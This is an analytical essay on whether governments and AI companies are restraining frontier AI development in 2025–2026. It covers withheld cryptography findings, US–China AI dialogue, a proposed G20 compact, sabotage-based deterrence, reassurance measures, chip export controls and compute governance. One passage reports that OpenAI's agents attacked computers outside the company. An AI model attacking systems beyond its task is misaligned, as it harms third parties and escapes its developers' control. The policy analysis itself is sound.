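On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) named no algorithms, and the companies said they were withholding their methods. They had told the US government first. They judged that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own adoption of those standards to the first half of 2027.

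The companies gave up scientific credit by this decision. Both had spent months advertising their models' discoveries in mathematics, and publishing an attack on widely used cryptography would have been an impressive demonstration. Security researchers have long told those who can repair a flaw before telling everyone else. The companies followed this custom, which is some evidence of a norm.

Calculation also favoured withholding the findings. Anthropic and OpenAI depend on secure networks themselves, and publishing an attack that criminals then used would have invited lawsuits and harsher laws. The companies told the government first, and its intelligence agencies have reason to exploit weaknesses in other countries' codes as well as to repair their own. Two laboratories found such weaknesses separately, so a third with similar models may soon find them too. Secrecy therefore gives other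 organisations a limited time to change their cryptography.

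## Governments and restraint in AI, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI slowed some of their work in 2026, but no great power had publicly limited its own frontier AI development by early December. The United States does limit the chips China can buy, which holds back a rival. Since 2023 China has made companies register chatbots and pass a security assessment before offering them to the public. Those rules mainly control political content and exempt development that never reaches the public. Neither policy makes a government give up an AI capability it wants for itself.

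### What Washington and Beijing wrote down

Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, less than two weeks after Amodei called for pacing. The two governments then announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical sentences from both governments, but the White House version uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the next round was due in November. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the two governments also planned a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

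An incident channel makes escalation by mistake less likely. In the summer OpenAI's agents had attacked computers outside the company. If such agents disabled a Chinese power network, Beijing would need to know quickly whether the American government had ordered it. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 for a similar reason. But an incident channel doesn't oblige the United States or China to slow down.

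Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump also warned that regulation could hamper innovation.

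The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC that the two leaders had also agreed on human involvement in military decisions. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) notes that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

| Understanding | Where it is recorded |
|---|---|
| Humans, not AI, control the decision to use nuclear weapons (Biden and Xi, Lima, November 2024) | Both governments' published accounts |
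| A dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents (Washington, September 2026) | Both governments' published statements |
| "Joint guardrails" (Shenzhen, November 2026) | Trump's remarks |
| Human involvement in military decisions made with AI (Shenzhen, November 2026) | Bessent's interview |

Bessent described the military understanding in two ways, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", then that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The second version is much weaker because it would allow a commander to order an attack and leave AI to choose every target. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the pledge would work.

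The pledge also involved little sacrifice. A Pentagon directive has required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" since 2012, and few commanders would want a machine to start a war. This fits the baseline explanation, in which governments ban uses that their armed forces don't want. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons is evidence against an internalised norm, at least in Washington.

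### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis two days earlier, and he warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027 and wants its members to adopt a "Manchester Compact". According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it would have four guardrails:

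- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks;
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these would limit how capable an AI system may be or how fast developers may improve it. The third would still be useful, because outside checks are a first step towards verifying a slowdown. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, was due to publish proposed standards before the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

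Britain would give up little. Its most important AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company, and Burnham wants international agreement before a dedicated British law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Governments with more to give up are less eager. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable among the obstacles.

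### Deterrence by sabotage

The calculation explanation predicts that a great power will slow down if racing ahead is likely to provoke a harmful response. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, based a proposal on this reasoning in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a state close to building superintelligence could dominate every other state, or lose control of its system and endanger them all, so rivals would sabotage its project before it succeeded. States that expected this would not try for dominance.

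Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Rivals could begin with spying, move to cyberattacks that quietly spoil a model's training, and finally bomb data centres. They want governments to make these steps clear to one another and to build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

An invented example shows how the argument depends on the estimated risks. A government thinks a rival's project has a 30 per cent chance of giving the rival dominance, which would be a loss of 100 for the government. Sabotage has a 50 per cent chance of stopping the project, so it prevents an expected loss of 15. It also carries a 10 per cent risk of a war that would bring a loss of 100, so its expected loss is 10. Sabotage is worthwhile, and a rival who knows this has a reason to hold back. If the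 government puts the chance of dominance at only 10 per cent, sabotage prevents an expected loss of just 5 and the threat is no longer credible. The same is true if the chance of dominance is 30 per cent but the risk of war is 20 per cent.

The first difficulty is knowing when to act. A nuclear test is unmistakable, and inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium. The proposal treats AI that conducts AI research by itself as the main danger, but this ability is developing gradually. Google DeepMind gave differing accounts within weeks of how much AI was speeding up its research, so a foreign government would struggle to tell whether the company had crossed a threshold.

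Progress is also hard to see from outside, because satellites can't show what a data centre's computers are doing. Jason Ross Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that states may therefore miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. Either mistake undermines deterrence. A developer who expects to be attacked whatever it does has little reason to hold back, and Iran's leaders may now be in that position.

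*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, questions the nuclear analogy. Mutual assured destruction discourages both sides from attacking first, whereas the AI version relies on a willingness to attack first. Sabotage doesn't always lead to war. Iran did not respond with open war when the computer worm Stuxnet damaged its centrifuges around 2010. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and neither did Iraq when Israel bombed its reactor. The United States and China could each answer an attack on their data centres with nuclear weapons. Even in 1964, before China had tested a bomb, President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack on its nuclear sites.

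No government has publicly threatened to attack a rival's data centres to prevent superintelligence, so the theory remains untested. It may still influence leaders who suspect that others believe it.

### Promising not to use an advantage

A state could also try to make such an attack unnecessary. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They use "restraint" to mean not exploiting an advantage, rather than not building the system that creates it. They want to prevent an adversary from starting a war before the United States gains that advantage.

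They think complete reassurance would be very hard to achieve but may not be needed. Suppose an adversary would lose 100 if the United States dominated it and 30 in a war to prevent this. It thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that AI can bring such dominance, a 90 per cent chance that the United States will get it first, and a 50 per cent chance that Washington would then use it to dominate. The expected loss from waiting is about 40, so the adversary attacks. If American measures reduced the chance of Washington using it to 30 per cent, the expected loss would fall to about 24 and the adversary would wait. An adversary who doubted that AI could bring dominance would need even less reassurance.

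Promises alone are unlikely to change these estimates much, because a government that planned to dominate others would make the same promises as one that didn't. Spending money to prove good intentions has the same weakness, since an aggressive government has even more to gain from avoiding an early war and would spend the money too. A penalty that applies only if a government breaks its promise works better. But if an aggressive government would gain 100 from dominance and lose 20 from a ruined reputation, it will still break its promise.

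The first of two deeper problems is what Patell and Guest call the power shift. A fine or boycott that would hurt a country today might mean little once AI had made it vastly richer and stronger. The second is that intentions change, especially when leaders do, as when Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear agreement with Iran.

The paper suggests combining several modest steps. American developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. Congress could close the exceptions that let a president delay telling it about covert action, and the government could adopt a policy against striking first with weapons derived from AI. Regular diplomacy would let Washington find out whether its promises were believable, and the dialogue agreed in September could help with this.

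Under more ambitious proposals, the United States would lose more by breaking its word. It could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control, use them remotely, and lose them if it attacked. Engineers might design weapons that work only in response to aggression, or systems that cut the power to military data centres after an American first strike. But an American government with overwhelming power might take its chips back by force, and adversaries could never be sure that it had no secret AI or unrestricted weapons elsewhere. Patell and Guest think Washington is very unlikely to accept such limits on its sovereignty today.

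### Chips as leverage

Most countries can't build frontier AI without American chips, cloud services or models, so the patron explanation applies to them much as it did to allies that wanted nuclear weapons. In 2024 the Emirati company G42 was cutting its ties with Chinese suppliers when it secured a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft. Since 2019, under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept ASML from selling its most advanced chipmaking machines to China. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026 showed that Washington can cut off allies' access to models too.

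Washington has used this leverage mainly to keep its clients away from China, and has not demanded that any of them slow down AI development. It has sometimes put selling chips ahead of controlling where they go. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on how many advanced chips most countries could buy, and the Trump administration withdrew them that May.

American companies need chips made in Taiwan, memory from South Korea and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands, so those countries could in principle stop American AI development. But they all depend on the United States for their defence, so it is hard to imagine them trying. China has no protector that could forbid it to build AI. It has bought American chips, but losing them can only slow its developers. That is denial rather than restraint, because the developers would go faster if they could.

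China also seems to be reducing its reliance on American chips. Bessent said in November that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was the H200, Nvidia's second-tier product, and that China had ordered few because it was building its own supply. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the limits again, including on chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved. If China expects to be cut off, it has good reason to find other suppliers, so each new restriction may weaken later ones.

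### How long the American lead would last

Around the start of 2026, Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. These figures cover only released models and predate most of the acceleration in 2026.

China is much further behind in chips than in models. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations predicted in December 2025 that Huawei would produce about 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". Chinese developers stay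 closer in models partly because they can learn from published research and from American products.

The lead formula converts these estimates into the time Chinese developers would take to catch up. If American developers worked at half the Chinese pace, Chinese developers would catch up in twice the length of the lead. The last column assumes, for illustration, that tighter chip controls slowed Chinese progress to three-quarters of its present speed.

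| American lead | Months at half pace, China unaffected | Months at half pace, China slowed by chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 | 16 |
| 7 months | 14 | 28 |
| 14 months | 28 | 56 |

With a seven-month lead, a national slowdown would gain seven months for safety work, or 14 with the tighter controls. That supports Amodei's case for combining a slowdown with controls, although nobody knows how much the controls slow China. Beijing is also likely to see them as an attempt to win, which would make an agreement harder to reach.

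### How the option could disappear

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines whether governments that don't want to slow AI now could still do so if they later wanted to. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting dangerous AI development. He imagines an agreement that bans training runs above a set amount of computing power, gathers AI chips into monitored data centres and restricts research that would make the limit useless.

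Such an agreement is possible because training is still hard to hide. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, and a handful of factories make almost all the advanced ones. Training could become easier to hide, because smuggling and ordinary sales are spreading chips to more places and new techniques may let developers train one model across many small sites. Training across many sites would also weaken the threat of sabotage, which works best against a few large targets.

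Better algorithms would have the same effect. Estimates of how fast they reduce the computing power needed for a given ability range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. If a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today, the same model could be trained in the same time on one chip after about ten and a half years at the slow rate, or in under three years at the fast one, and inspectors can't watch every computer.

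The third danger is that someone builds the dangerous model first. A finished model can run on a few chips. The largest openly released ones take up about a terabyte, less than many home computers can store, so nobody can prove to a rival that every copy is gone. Barnett's definition of a dangerous model includes those that could help build more dangerous successors, and by that definition the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic is already a warning.

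Politics could also close off the option. Economies may come to depend on continued progress, AI companies may lobby harder, and a war between the United States and China would end any talks. Barnett finds some encouragement in the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear forces despite deep mistrust.

He recommends that governments locate existing chips, build location tracking into new ones, rent out computing power instead of selling chips to many small buyers, and keep the supply chain concentrated. American policy in 2026 only partly matches this advice. Controls on chipmaking machines keep production concentrated, but restrictions on chips encourage China to build a separate industry that American officials can't monitor.

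Barnett admits that nobody can identify a point of no return in advance, and therefore advises acting early. That advice is persuasive for measures that place little burden on companies, such as chip tracking, which lets them continue developing AI. It is weaker for restrictions on research, which have immediate drawbacks and whose benefits depend on how dangerous future models turn out to be.
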